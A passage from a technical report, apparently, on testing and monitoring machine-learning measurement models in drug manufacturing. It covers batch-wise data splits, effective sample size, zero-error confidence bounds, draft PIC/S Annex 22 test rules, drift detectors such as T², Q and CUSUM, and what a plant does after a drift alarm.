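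Simulation does have an advantage for controllers, because an engineer can increase the process gain on a digital line until control becomes unstable. Doing this on a real line would be costly and possibly unsafe. The engineer can then check that the real line responds as predicted by making a few runs well away from the point of instability, where the simulation predicts stable control.

It is less clear how regulators would treat these data under draft Annex 22. PIC/S's caution applies to generating test data in general and mentions generative AI only as an example, so it probably covers fully simulated spectra. An image of a deliberately cracked vial is a real measurement of a real object. A real spectrum with a computed tilt falls between these two cases. A company could reasonably use simulated disturbances to decide which real runs to carry out, and base its acceptance figures on production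 samples and disturbed runs, reported separately. Neither simulated nor disturbed runs can reproduce a supplier's unannounced process change, because nobody at the plant knows what to imitate.

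## Why a good test result can mislead: independence and sample size

A test can cover every condition on a plant's list and still make a model look better than it is. This happens when the test samples are too closely related to the training samples, or when thousands of readings come from only a few batches.

### Leakage from training data into test data

Leakage means that information about the test samples reaches the model during development. In a drug plant, this usually happens because samples from the same batch are in both the training and test sets. Suppose a probe in a feed frame records a spectrum every four seconds, 800 in each of 12 batches, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the 9,600 spectra to training and 20% to testing. The chance that both immediate neighbours of a test spectrum are also in the test set is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 96% of the test spectra have an immediate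 neighbour in the training set.

The harm is clear with a deliberately crude model that stores the training spectra and gives each new spectrum the reference value of the most similar stored one. All the powder in a batch comes from the same lots of drug and filler and is measured with the same lamp at similar humidity, so the closest match will usually come from the same batch and have a similar drug content. The model would do very well on this test without having learned how the drug absorbs light. For a new batch, it would return the drug content of whichever old batch had the most similar spectrum.

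PLS models and neural networks can also learn the peculiarities of batches, though less completely. Suppose a model's error has two independent parts, an offset shared by the whole batch and a part that varies from spectrum to spectrum, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If training on some of a batch's spectra lets the model remove that batch's offset, a random split gives an RMSEP of 0.7. Holding out whole batches gives √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1.0, which is the error to expect on the next batch.

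An online textbook demonstrates the effect with Raman data from drug manufacturing. *9.1 Illustrative Data* describes 15 cell cultures in 5-litre bioreactors and three in large ones, with glucose measured daily for 14 days. The data are real but were modified to protect confidentiality. Days from the same bioreactor are correlated, so *9.2 What are the Experimental Unit and the Unit of Prediction?* advises holding out whole bioreactors for testing. In *9.6 Impacts of Data Processing on Modeling*, every model had a lower error when the data were split by day than when they were split by bioreactor, whichever way the spectra were preprocessed.

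Medical Raman studies give a rough idea of how large the effect can be. *Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopy Data for Classifying Cancers* lists the best accuracies from published studies. Five that split their data by individual spectrum reached 90 to 97.7% (average 94.6%), and nine that split by sample or patient reached 62.5 to 99% (average 85.6%). Other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap, and two of the nine exceeded 98%.

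### Four ways to split the data

The right split depends on what the plant wants to know.

| Split | What the test set contains | Production question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Spectra from batches that are also in the training set | How well does the model fill gaps in a batch it has already learned from? |
| Batch-wise | Whole batches | How well will it do on another batch made under similar conditions? |
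| Time-ordered | Every batch after a certain date | How well will it do in the coming months, as materials and equipment change? |
| Site-wise | Every batch from one site | How well will it do at a site that supplied no training data? |

A random split rarely measures what plant staff need to know. The difference between batch-wise and time-ordered splits is easier to miss. Suppose a technician replaces the lamp in June. If a developer picks whole batches at random from the year for training, some will come from after the replacement, and the model will learn what spectra look like under the new lamp. When the next lamp is installed, the model will not have been trained on any spectra from it. Training on January to May and testing on June onwards reproduces that situation, but the test covers only one lamp change and half a year's weather.

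Batches can also be closely related. Peng and colleagues used leave-one-batch-out testing on the CSL cultures. They trained on all runs but one, tested on that one and repeated this for every run. A held-out run could still have sister runs from the same experiment in the training set. The glucose model's error was about three times as large on the two later runs with a new cell line and feed.

Peng and colleagues call the later runs a "cold start" because no earlier run had a similar configuration. They note that production-scale runs are typically warm starts, since the settings stay within a fixed range. The batch-wise figure may therefore be a fair forecast for an established product, but the errors on the later runs are a better guide for a new one.

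*An Interpretable Kolmogorov–Arnold Network for FTIR Detection and Quantification of Adulteration*, a study of infrared tests for adulterated food, tests performance on new blends and on new brands separately. For each type of food, the researchers prepared 55 blends from five brands at 11 levels of adulteration. They kept all scans of a blend together in either the training set or the test set. Each brand still appeared in both sets, so they ran a separate test on new brands. A drug maker could likewise run separate tests on new blends and on new suppliers of filler.

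Even with a batch-wise split, information from the test batches can leak into the model if a developer uses all the batches to choose wavelengths, scaling or the number of PLS components. The food researchers avoided this by making all these choices using only the training data.

Repeating a random split does not create new evidence either. *A Specimen-Separated Machine Learning Benchmark Toward Real-Time Tissue-Type Identification in Guided Surgery* randomly split a set of tissue specimens into training and test sets ten times. According to the paper, the ten test sets overlap, so the results are not ten independent evaluations, and their spread shows how much the outcome depends on which specimens the model trained on. Likewise, a plant that splits 12 batches in ten different ways still has data from only 12 batches.

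### Why 9,600 readings can be worth only 24

Even a test set with no link to the training data can contain less information than its size suggests, because readings from the same batch tend to have similar errors. With n readings in total, m per batch and a correlation ρ between the errors of any two readings from the same batch,

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is also the share of the error variance that comes from differences between batches. In the example above, the two parts of the error are equally large, so ρ = 0.5. For 12 batches of 800 spectra, the effective size is 9,600 ÷ (1 + 799 × 0.5), or about 24. The 9,600 readings contain about as much information about the model's average error as 24 independent readings would. Averaging more spectra from the same 12 batches would not remove the batch offsets.

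If the standard deviation is 1 point, treating the readings as independent gives a standard error for the average of 1/√9,600, or 0.01 points. The correct figure is 1/√24, or 0.2 points. An average error of 0.15 points would look like a definite bias under the first calculation, although it could easily be chance.

| Correlation within a batch, ρ | Effective size of 9,600 readings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,600 |
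| 0.01 | 1,068 |
| 0.1 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 1 | 12 |

A correlation (ρ) of only 0.01 removes almost 90% of the apparent sample. When ρ = 0.5, recording 1,600 spectra per batch instead of 800 leaves the effective sample size at 24, whereas spreading the original 9,600 spectra over 24 batches doubles it to 48.

Whether a reading counts as a new observation depends on what has changed since the last one. *DNA Fragment Length Analysis Using Machine Learning Assisted Vibrational Spectroscopy* distinguishes repeats, which are spectra taken without moving the sample, from replicates, which are taken after replacing or repositioning it. On a tablet line, ten scans of one tablet left in place are repeats. Taking the tablet out and putting it back between scans shows how positioning affects the reading, but measuring the effect of variation in the filler requires tablets made with another lot of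 it.

The cautious approach is to count each unit once. *GC-Derived Volatile Profiling of Commercial Thyme and Oregano Labeled Products* averaged the two near-infrared spectra of each product before splitting the data and reported an effective sample size of 110, which is what the formula gives for 220 spectra when ρ = 1. Counting batches is also sensible in a plant because 12 batches give only a rough estimate of ρ. Another limitation is that the formula treats all pairs of readings within a batch alike, although readings taken seconds apart usually have more similar errors than readings taken hours apart.

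Even separate batches may share a cause of error. In the textbook example, all 18 bioreactors received cells from the same batch, so the data cannot show how a model would perform with cells from a different batch.

Johnson and Kuhn, in *What They Forgot to Tell You About Machine Learning*, avoid correlation within batches by taking one Raman sample from each of 60 small bioreactors. They trained a PLS model for product concentration on 45 of the samples and tested it on the other 15. The error was 1.77 in cross-validation on the training samples and 1.93 on the test samples, for concentrations from 85 to 115. The two figures agree well, but testing on only 15 samples leaves the true error uncertain. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.0.

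### What a test without errors proves

For a model that accepts or rejects units, suppose the true error rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of making no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

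| Claim, with 95% confidence | Independent trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the model makes one error, the first two claims need 93 and 473 trials.

A plant can measure how often a camera misses a rare defect, such as a crack, only by testing it on vials with that defect. At the earlier rate of one cracked vial in 10,000, a random sample of 299 vials has only a 3% chance of including even one. If the camera makes no errors on this sample, the plant has learned that it seldom rejects good vials, but almost nothing about whether it detects cracks. To support a miss rate below 5%, the plant needs 59 different cracked vials, and it would ordinarily have to produce about 590,000 vials to get that many. Fifty-nine photographs of one cracked vial count as one trial, and 59 vials cracked by the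 same faulty machine may provide little more evidence.

The more common the defect, the stricter the claim about the miss rate needs to be. If one vial in 10,000 were cracked, a 5% miss rate would let through five cracked vials per million, and a 1% miss rate would let through one. If cracks became ten times as common, both figures would rise tenfold.

Dividing the results into subgroups makes the bounds much weaker. Suppose that, in the earlier 12-run plan for a tablet line, a run counts as an error if its average estimate is more than 2 points off. The table shows what the plant can conclude if no run counts as an error.

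| Group | Runs | 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| One filler lot | 3 | 63% |
| One humidity band or fill level | 4 | 53% |
| One line | 6 | 39% |
| Whole plan | 12 | 22% |

Getting each lot's bound below 5% would take 59 error-free runs per lot, or 236 runs across the four lots. With fewer runs, the plan can reveal a large weakness, but a clean result is poor evidence that there is none. Requiring zero errors can also reject good models. A model with a true error rate of 1%, which may be acceptable, has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 59 trials. Allowing a few errors would reject fewer good models but require more samples.

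A small test can provide more information about a measurement model, because the size of each error is informative. If the errors in 12 run averages have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a standard statistical calculation gives 95% confidence that the errors for at least 95% of runs lie within ±1.6 points. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed. A brittle model may well violate that assumption, since it can be accurate on eleven lots and six points off on the twelfth.

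### How repeated use wears out a test set

Each time developers look at a test result and then change the model, the test set becomes a little more like tuning data. Johnson and Kuhn say they have often seen practitioners tune a model by cross-validation, check it on the test set and repeat until the result is acceptable. They give no count, but the effect of this repeated testing on the error bounds can be calculated.

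A model with a true error rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without an error. If a team tries ten versions with that same error rate, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. In practice, the versions tend to fail on the same samples, which lowers this figure. But developers can also see which samples failed and adjust the next version to suit them, which raises it.

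In their own example, Johnson and Kuhn used the 15 test samples only to test the final model. To choose settings, they tried 25 combinations for each set of candidate models and checked each combination with 50 different divisions of the 45 training samples.

### Test-data rules in draft Annex 22

The only PIC/S sentence on sample size, in clause 5.2, calls for "adequate statistical confidence" in the test as a whole and in each subgroup. It gives no numbers, so a company has to choose and defend its own. For example, to claim with 95% confidence that a camera catches at least 95% of each type of defect, the company needs to test it on 59 examples of each type, and the camera must catch them all.

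Section 6 of the draft is more detailed. It lets a company collect test data after developing the model or set them aside before training starts. Collecting them afterwards automatically produces a time-ordered test. If the company sets data aside, the developers must never have had access to them. The company must keep the data in an access-controlled store that logs every access and change, with no copies elsewhere. It must also record which data it has used for testing, when and how many times.

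Staff who have had access to the test data should not help train or tune the same model, because knowing which vials are in the test could influence their choices even if they never train on the images. If an organisation is too small for this, a person who may have had access can work on the model only together with a colleague who has not had access.

PIC/S sets no limit on how often a company may reuse a test set. Knowing the number of uses still helps, because an inspector can give less weight to a pass on the tenth attempt than to one on the first. PIC/S also requires the company to document, investigate and justify any failure to meet the acceptance criteria, which makes it harder to retune a model quietly until it passes.

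The draft is less clear about leakage through batches. It says that physical objects in the final test should not have been used in training or tuning, unless the features are independent. That stops a developer from training on one photograph of a vial and testing on another photograph of the same vial. But two tablets from the same batch are different objects, so a literal reading would allow a random split within the batch. The draft also requires the test to show that the model performs well on new data from its intended use. A careful company would take this to mean holding out whole batches for the test, and it would help if the final text stated this explicitly.

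### Products made in only a few batches

Many medicines will never have enough batches. A company that makes six batches a year needs almost ten years to collect 59. After one year without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 39%, and after five years it is still about 10%. In their review of small data sets in bioprocessing, Peng and colleagues attribute the shortage to the cost and duration of each run, so faster instruments will not solve it. *9.6 Impacts of Data Processing on Modeling* adds that when there are few units, one unusual unit can change both the estimated performance and the developer's choice of settings.

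One option is to pool data from several products, which works best when the model measures the same substance in each. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells Raman analysers, says that its "core" models for glucose and lactate transferred very well across cell lines, media, scales and instruments. This is a vendor's claim, but results from the pooled models from four industrial sites are consistent with it. Tablet makers have less to gain from pooling because each product usually contains a different drug.

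Batches pooled from several products also provide less information than the same number of independent batches. Ten products with six batches each give 60 batches, but if the errors within a product have a correlation of 0.5, those 60 are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. If the test finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then roughly 16%. That bound applies to the average across similar products, so the rate for one product could still be much higher.

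A company can also use prior knowledge. Peng and colleagues' review covers Bayesian methods, which combine new data with what was known beforehand, and hybrid models, which combine data with scientific knowledge of the process. If earlier evidence were worth 40 error-free batches, 19 more would bring the total to 59. But the 40 are hard to justify, because the earlier evidence is relevant only if the new batches resemble the old ones, and a brittle model tends to fail when the new batches differ.

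Narrowing the permitted use reduces the number of subgroups that need testing, but not the number of batches needed within each remaining one.

Staged release with extra laboratory checks is the most convincing reply because nobody has to assume that the model is good. At first, the model runs alongside laboratory tests of every batch, and the laboratory results decide release. Each batch adds an independent trial, and the company reduces laboratory testing only when the accumulated results meet a limit set in advance. A product with six batches a year may never meet that limit, in which case the model remains a supplement to laboratory testing and the company saves less than it had hoped.

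## Detecting drift in a running plant

Staff can look for drift in a model's inputs, its outputs and its errors against the reference method. Inputs and outputs are available almost immediately, but only the errors show directly whether the estimates are right.

| Signal | How soon it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as spectra | Within seconds | A change in the true answer that leaves the spectrum as it was |
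| Outputs, such as estimated drug content | Within seconds | The same, plus a bias that a controller cancels out on the display |
| Errors against the reference method | After hours or days | A shift that comes and goes between laboratory samples |

Zhuo and colleagues put the response time of infrared instruments with fixed filters at 10 to 50 milliseconds. Instruments that record a full spectrum take from a fraction of a second to several seconds. Laboratory values are far scarcer. The CSL cell cultures had one or two a day, compared with about 32 spectra.

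A model's outputs are easy to plot, and a drop in the average estimate from 100% to 97% would be obvious. Either a weaker blend or a fault in the model could cause that drop.

Some lines have a faster reference than the laboratory. *Process analytical technology in continuous manufacturing of a commercial pharmaceutical product* (2018) describes an NIR calibration that used the manufacturing equipment's own weight measurements as its reference at an FDA-approved commercial site. A plant could also compare those weights with the NIR estimates minute by minute during production. A lasting gap would show that something had changed, but not which measurement was wrong.

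### Hotelling's T² and the Q residual

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes the calibration spectra by the few directions in which they vary most. For a new spectrum, let d be its deviation from the average calibration spectrum at each wavelength. Multiplying d by a direction p, wavelength by wavelength, and adding up the results gives a score t for that direction. Hotelling's T² combines the scores:

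T² = t₁²/s₁² + t₂²/s₂² + … + tₐ²/sₐ²

where s is the standard deviation of each score among the calibration samples. T² therefore measures how far the spectrum lies from the centre within the model's own directions. The Q residual measures what those directions cannot reproduce:

e = d − (t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + tₐpₐ)

Q = e₁² + e₂² + … (one term for each wavelength)

An invented model uses two wavelengths and has one direction, p = (0.6, 0.8), which is the drug's pattern. Deviations are in thousandths of an absorbance unit. The score has a standard deviation of 10 and rises by 5 for each percentage point of drug. At the 5% level, the limit for T² is about 3.8, and the limit for Q, based on the calibration residuals, is about 15.

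| Spectrum | Deviations | Score | T² | Q | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blend | +9, +7 | 11 | 1.2 | 9 | None |
| Blend with 8 points too much drug | +24, +32 | 40 | 16 | 0 | T² |
| Blend with an unfamiliar ingredient | +8, −6 | 0 | 0 | 100 | Q |

A plant needs both statistics because each misses a fault that the other detects. The strong blend changes the readings in the usual pattern but by too much, so only T² alarms. The unfamiliar ingredient raises one reading and lowers the other, which the drug never does, so only Q alarms.

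Real models have more directions and are often calibrated on few samples, which makes the standard deviations uncertain and the limits wider. With three directions, the 5% limit for T² is 7.8 for a very large calibration set and about 9.9 for 30 samples.

*Partial Least Squares, Experimental Design, and Near-Infrared Spectrophotometry*, a laboratory study of nitric acid, used T² with a 5% limit to flag unreliable predictions. The researchers deliberately introduced bubbles into some samples. The resulting spectra resembled normal ones in shape but were much less intense, and their T² values exceeded the limit. Q suits a different fault, in which one of several redundant sensors departs from its usual relation to the others. *Automated multivariate analysis of multi-sensor data submitted online*, a study of environmental monitoring, explains that Q rises in this case. Engineers can also split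 T² or Q into contributions from each variable to find the cause. On a tablet line, a large contribution near 1940 nm would point to water.

A 5% limit is too strict for individual spectra on a fast line. At one spectrum every four seconds, about 45 of the 900 spectra taken each hour would exceed the limit in normal operation. Requiring three in a row would delay the alarm by eight seconds but cut false alarms to about one every nine hours if successive spectra were independent. They seldom are, so the real rate would be higher.

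### Why inputs cannot reveal a pure concept shift

Neither T² nor Q detects the earlier film on the probe window, which makes a blend at 98% of target look like one at 100%. In the invented model, the weak blend has deviations of −6 and −8, which give a T² of 1. The film adds +6 and +8, so the spectrum matches the model's average exactly and both T² and Q are zero.

No statistic calculated only from the inputs X can detect a pure concept shift, which changes the relationship between X and the output Y but leaves P(X) unchanged. The statistic has the same distribution before and after the shift, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will alarm on 5% of the shifted data, as it did on normal data. The same is true of the model's outputs and confidence scores, because the model calculates them from X.

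Detecting such a shift requires a measurement from outside the model. As one inexpensive check, a technician can scan a sealed tablet of known content every morning. If the model's estimate of that content changes, the instrument or its window has changed. This check cannot detect a binder that dissolves more slowly, so a plant also needs laboratory tests on a fixed schedule. Testing only after an input alarm would miss a pure concept shift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the correct output changes but the distribution of inputs does not.

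### Control charts on reference errors

A control chart plots each error (estimate minus reference value) in order of time. The simplest kind alarms when a single error lies more than three standard deviations from zero. That works for large, sudden errors but is slow to catch a small bias. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence instead. With errors in units of their standard deviation,

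new sum = max(0, old sum + error − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary scatter from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h, and a mirror-image sum tracks negative errors.

Suppose k = 0.5, h = 4 and a new bias produces errors of 1.2, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.3, 0.7 and 1.5. The sum runs 0.7, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 2.9, 3.1 and 4.1, so the chart alarms on the seventh sample, although no single error came near 3. Standard calculations for independent, normally distributed errors give these averages:

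| Chart | Samples between false alarms | Samples to detect a bias of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single errors beyond ±3 | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10 |

With h = 5, the CUSUM chart is better on both measures, but eight or ten laboratory results can take a long time to collect. Eight results take four to eight days in a two-week cell culture sampled once or twice a day, and 16 months for a product made in six batches a year with one result per batch.

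Machine-learning researchers use similar detectors on classification errors. *Ensemble learning-based online sequential pre-interference extreme learning* describes a version with two thresholds for the error rate, one for a warning and a higher one for drift. A drug plant could order extra laboratory samples when the error rate crosses the warning threshold, and take the model out of use only when it crosses the drift threshold.

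### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares a window of recent data with a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one variable at a time. For every value it compares the share of old readings and the share of new readings at or below that value, and takes the largest gap:

D = largest |old share − new share|

With 100 independent readings in each set, D exceeds 0.19 by chance about 5% of the time. If 50 of 100 old estimates were below 100% of target but only 30 of 100 new ones are, D is at least 0.20, so the test raises an alarm.

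Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole spectra. It needs a similarity function that is 1 for identical spectra and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average similarity within old + average similarity within new − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both sets have an average internal similarity of 0.8 and the similarity between them is also 0.8, the result is zero. If the similarity between them falls to 0.5, the result is 0.6. To set a limit, software shuffles the old and new spectra together many times and records the values that arise by chance. MMD can detect that two wavelengths no longer rise and fall together even if each has the same distribution as before, a change that separate KS tests would miss.

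Both tests, in their usual form, assume independent readings, but spectra from the same batch are not independent. In the earlier example, each batch has 800 spectra, and the standard deviation is 0.7 points both within and between batches. The 5% limit for a KS test comparing two such batches is 0.068, and a difference of 0.12 points between their averages is enough to reach it. About nine in ten pairs of ordinary batches would therefore set off the alarm. The plant should instead set the limit from the differences it has seen between good batches.

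### Confidence scores and "undecided" results

A classifier can leave uncertain cases to a person. For instance, a camera system might accept vials with a calculated defect probability below 10%, reject those above 90% and send the rest to an inspector. If 2% of a batch of 100,000 falls in between, the inspector looks at 2,000 vials. A rise in that share from 2% to 6% would also be an early sign of drift.

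Section 9 of the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S takes this approach. During testing, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable. A threshold should ensure that the model makes predictions "only when suitable", and the company should consider an "undecided" outcome when confidence is very low. The draft sets no value for the threshold. A PLS model has no built-in confidence score, but T² and Q can serve the same purpose, since a plant can reject any estimate whose spectrum exceeds either limit.

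A model can be confident and wrong, so high confidence is weak evidence that a prediction is right, although low confidence is still a useful warning. In the clopidogrel experiment by Smith and colleagues, the model assigned the altered spectrum to the wrong crystal form with a probability above 95%. Results from aerial photographs are also discouraging. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of images and tested them on others. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on a new collection. They then tried to use the network's highest class probability to recognise the unfamiliar images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, this method scored 0.72, and the best of the six methods tested on single images scored 0.77.

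### The price of fewer false alarms

*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) gives workable definitions from sensor-network monitoring. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. A missed alarm is a fault that never triggers an alarm. A false alarm is any alarm on a healthy sensor, including a sensor that later develops a fault.

Suppose a plant tests 20 independent inputs every day at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm on a day without drift is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At the 0.1% level it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Over 250 production days without drift, the plant would expect false alarms on about 160 days at the 5% level and about five days at the 0.1% level. The Bonferroni correction sets the level for each test by dividing the desired daily false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a daily rate of 5%, each test would use 5% ÷ 20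 = 0.25%.

Real drift also takes longer to detect with stricter limits. The last two columns below assume that one input shifts by two standard deviations and that daily test results are independent.

| Level for each test | Days with a false alarm | Average delay | Chance of missing a shift that lasts five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 2 days | 3% |
| 0.25% | 5% | 7 days | 44% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10 days | 60% |

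A plant can reduce false alarms more easily by running fewer tests. Replacing separate tests on 20 wavelengths with T² and Q leaves two tests, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10% a day even at the 5% level. Real inputs also tend to be correlated, so false alarms cluster on fewer days than the formula predicts.

The survey *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes two standards for a valid drift detector. Either the detector is guaranteed to reach the right decision given enough data, or it limits the chance of a false alarm on any data stream. The second standard is more practical for a drug plant with few batches, because the plant may never collect enough data for the first guarantee to apply.

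### False alarms and delay in other industries

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census income data. On days without drift, the daily records came at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. One of the five detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a variable into bins and calculates

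PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Singh used ten bins and the customary limit of 0.2, and repeated each setting with five random seeds.

| Records per day | PSI: days with a false alarm, out of 30 | KS: days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The PSI result makes sense because, with ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives a sample of n records an average PSI of roughly 9 ÷ n, or 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. A plant that applied the customary limit to a few dozen laboratory results would get almost constant alarms. MMD rarely gave a false alarm but missed almost all the drift, which Singh had put into a single variable, age. The KS test detected drift on up to 90% of the days it was present, and larger shifts were easier to detect.

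The KS false-alarm counts deserve more caution. A single independent test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and Singh's data had 14 variables, yet the counts never exceed 0.4. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables give identical counts with and without it. Singh gives the corrected level as about 0.007, although 0.05 ÷ 14 is 0.0036. The study is good evidence against using PSI on small samples, but it is a poor guide to how often a KS test will raise alarms elsewhere.

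*KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts on clinical risk models with artificially injected drift, using alarm limits of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations. Higher limits gave fewer false alarms but longer delays. At the middle limit, the charts detected the drift in 40 of 48 runs. All 27 false alarms came from five runs with the same random seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another seed. *KAISEN* recommends no default limit, and advises users to fix an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrate the limit on their own stable data. It also notes that average delay excludes runs where the drift is missed, which makes high limits look faster than they are.

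Window length involves a similar trade-off. Almansour and Tonguz compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 images and found that detection generally improved with longer windows, though some tests did well even with 16 images while others needed many more. The reported timings exclude the wait for a window to fill, which is usually the larger part of the delay in a drug plant. A window of 64 fills in just over four minutes if the plant records a spectrum every four seconds, but takes about two months with one laboratory sample a day.

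When drift is gradual, an early alarm is not always a sign of good detection. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* added a steadily growing distortion to the electricity data for March. The detector ADWIN compares the averages of older and newer data. With a distortion that reached 10% by the end of the month, ADWIN first alarmed on 23 March, when the distortion was about 7.5%. With one that reached 50%, it alarmed earlier, on 11 March, but the distortion would already have been about 18%. Another detector, KSWIN, alarmed on 15 March whatever the size of the drift, so it may have been reacting to something else in the data.

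### Evidence from drug production

Published accounts from drug plants cover which checks exist better than how well they work. At the commercial site in the 2018 study, a PCA model identified the powder blend and checked whether it was similar to the calibration blends, a task for which T² and Q are suited. Vertex's warning limits apply to its NIR estimates, which are the model's output, so they cannot distinguish a bad blend from a bad model. Figures for detection rate, delay and false alarms are much harder to find for working drug lines than for census records or electricity demand.

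A plant can produce its own performance figures for a drift detector. Running the detector over a year of spectra from good batches gives the false-alarm rate under real variation between lots, seasons and lamps. Deliberately disturbed runs, such as those with moist powder or a film on the window, give the detection rate and delay for each type of drift. There are few such runs, however. As in the 12-run coverage plan, success on all 12 independent runs supports only the claim that the detection rate is at least 78%.

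The CSL cultures would also make a useful test, since all the spectra exist. The glucose model did badly on the two later runs. An engineer could check whether T² or Q would have raised an alarm on the first day of each, and how often they would have raised one during the 34 earlier runs.

### Testing whether a detected shift does harm

The blend with an unfamiliar ingredient had a Q of 100 but a score of zero. If the model's estimate depends only on the score, the ingredient does not change the estimate. If the drug content has not changed either, the alarm is correct and the estimate is still right, so the size of Q does not indicate the size of the error.

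*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the harm from a shift by reproducing it on older data whose true answers are known. If the population has changed, an engineer can give more weight to the older samples that resemble the new ones. If the way data are recorded has changed, the engineer can alter the older inputs in the same way and keep their true answers.

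The example model predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which measures classification performance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting older samples | Altering older inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half of the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
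| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the kind of change it was designed for, but did worse on the other kind than assuming no change. When both changes occurred together, neither method beat that assumption. Leest and colleagues found that representing the two changes separately and then combining them generally improved the estimates. The tests used real customer data with simulated faults.

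In a drug plant, more humid weather changes the population of tablets. Suppose the typical error is 0.5 points on dry tablets and 2 points on humid ones. If the share of humid tablets rises from 10% to 50%, reweighting raises the expected average error from 0.65 to 1.25 points. A film on the window changes how the spectra are recorded, so the engineer would add the film's measured spectrum to stored spectra and see how far the estimates move. Reweighting assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, and altering the spectra assumes that the engineer has found the right cause.

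Fresh laboratory results avoid both assumptions, and a few are enough to detect a large bias. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points between tablets, the average error over four tablets has a standard error of 0.35 points. A bias of 2 points would be nearly six times that. Detecting a bias of 0.3 points would take far more tablets, but a bias that small also matters less.

### What draft Annex 22 asks for during operation

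Clause 10.3 of the PIC/S draft requires regular monitoring of the model's performance, as defined by its metrics, to detect changes in the computerised system, such as deteriorating or changed lighting. Clause 10.4 requires regular checks that the input data are still within the model's sample space and intended use, with defined metrics for input drift.

A company can meet clause 10.4 with T², Q or a two-sample test, without any laboratory work. Clause 10.3 is more demanding because metrics such as the share of defects caught require true answers. Read strictly, it would oblige a company to keep doing some reference testing for as long as it uses the model, which would reduce the savings from real-time release. That reading seems right, because input monitoring cannot reveal a pure concept shift. But the draft does not specify how often to test, which statistics to use, how many false alarms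 are acceptable or what to do after an alarm.

### After an alarm

The plant first has to decide which material is in doubt. Li's slides show Vertex segregating material when an in-process control fails or when production leaves its design space, the approved range of conditions. After a drift alarm, the material in doubt goes back to the last independent check that gave a good result. On a hypothetical line that makes 100,000 tablets an hour, about 7,000 tablets pass before a detector that needs 64 spectra can respond. If the only check is a daily laboratory test, up to 2.4 million tablets may be in doubt.

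When the alarm sounds, the plant has to divert more than the powder at the probe, because blenders mix that powder with powder that entered earlier and later. It has to start the diversion early and end it late, based on how long powder stays in the equipment. Tablets already in a container can go on hold while the laboratory tests samples from across the doubtful period.

Operators should immediately disconnect a suspect estimate from any controller that uses it. They can then hold the feeders at settings that earlier tests supported, or control them by weight. A cell culture allows fewer choices because staff can't divert part of a tank. They can take a sample by hand, set the glucose pump from the laboratory result, and sample more often until they trust the probe again. On a vial line, inspectors can re-examine every vial processed since the last good check.

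Meanwhile, a technician can scan the sealed reference tablet before and after cleaning the window. If the estimate returns to normal, the film on the window was probably the cause. The quality unit should still use the laboratory method to decide what to do with material made before the cleaning, and should not release it merely because the next few spectra look normal.

If the laboratory results show the estimates were wrong, the plant keeps using the laboratory method until it has removed the cause or updated the model under change control. If the estimates were right, the shift was harmless at that size, and engineers may want to widen the limit that caused the alarm. They should first test the wider limit on recorded examples of harmful shifts, because a plant that widens its limits after every harmless alarm will eventually get no alarms, even for harmful shifts.

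## Retraining and recalibrating: methods and results

A drift alarm alone is no reason to change a model. If the content reading on a tablet line rises from 100% to 102% of target, the cause could be a film on the probe window, a new lot of filler or a drug feeder that runs too fast, and each needs a different response. To tell them apart, a technician can scan the sealed reference tablet, which contains 100% of target, and the laboratory can run HPLC on tablets from the line.

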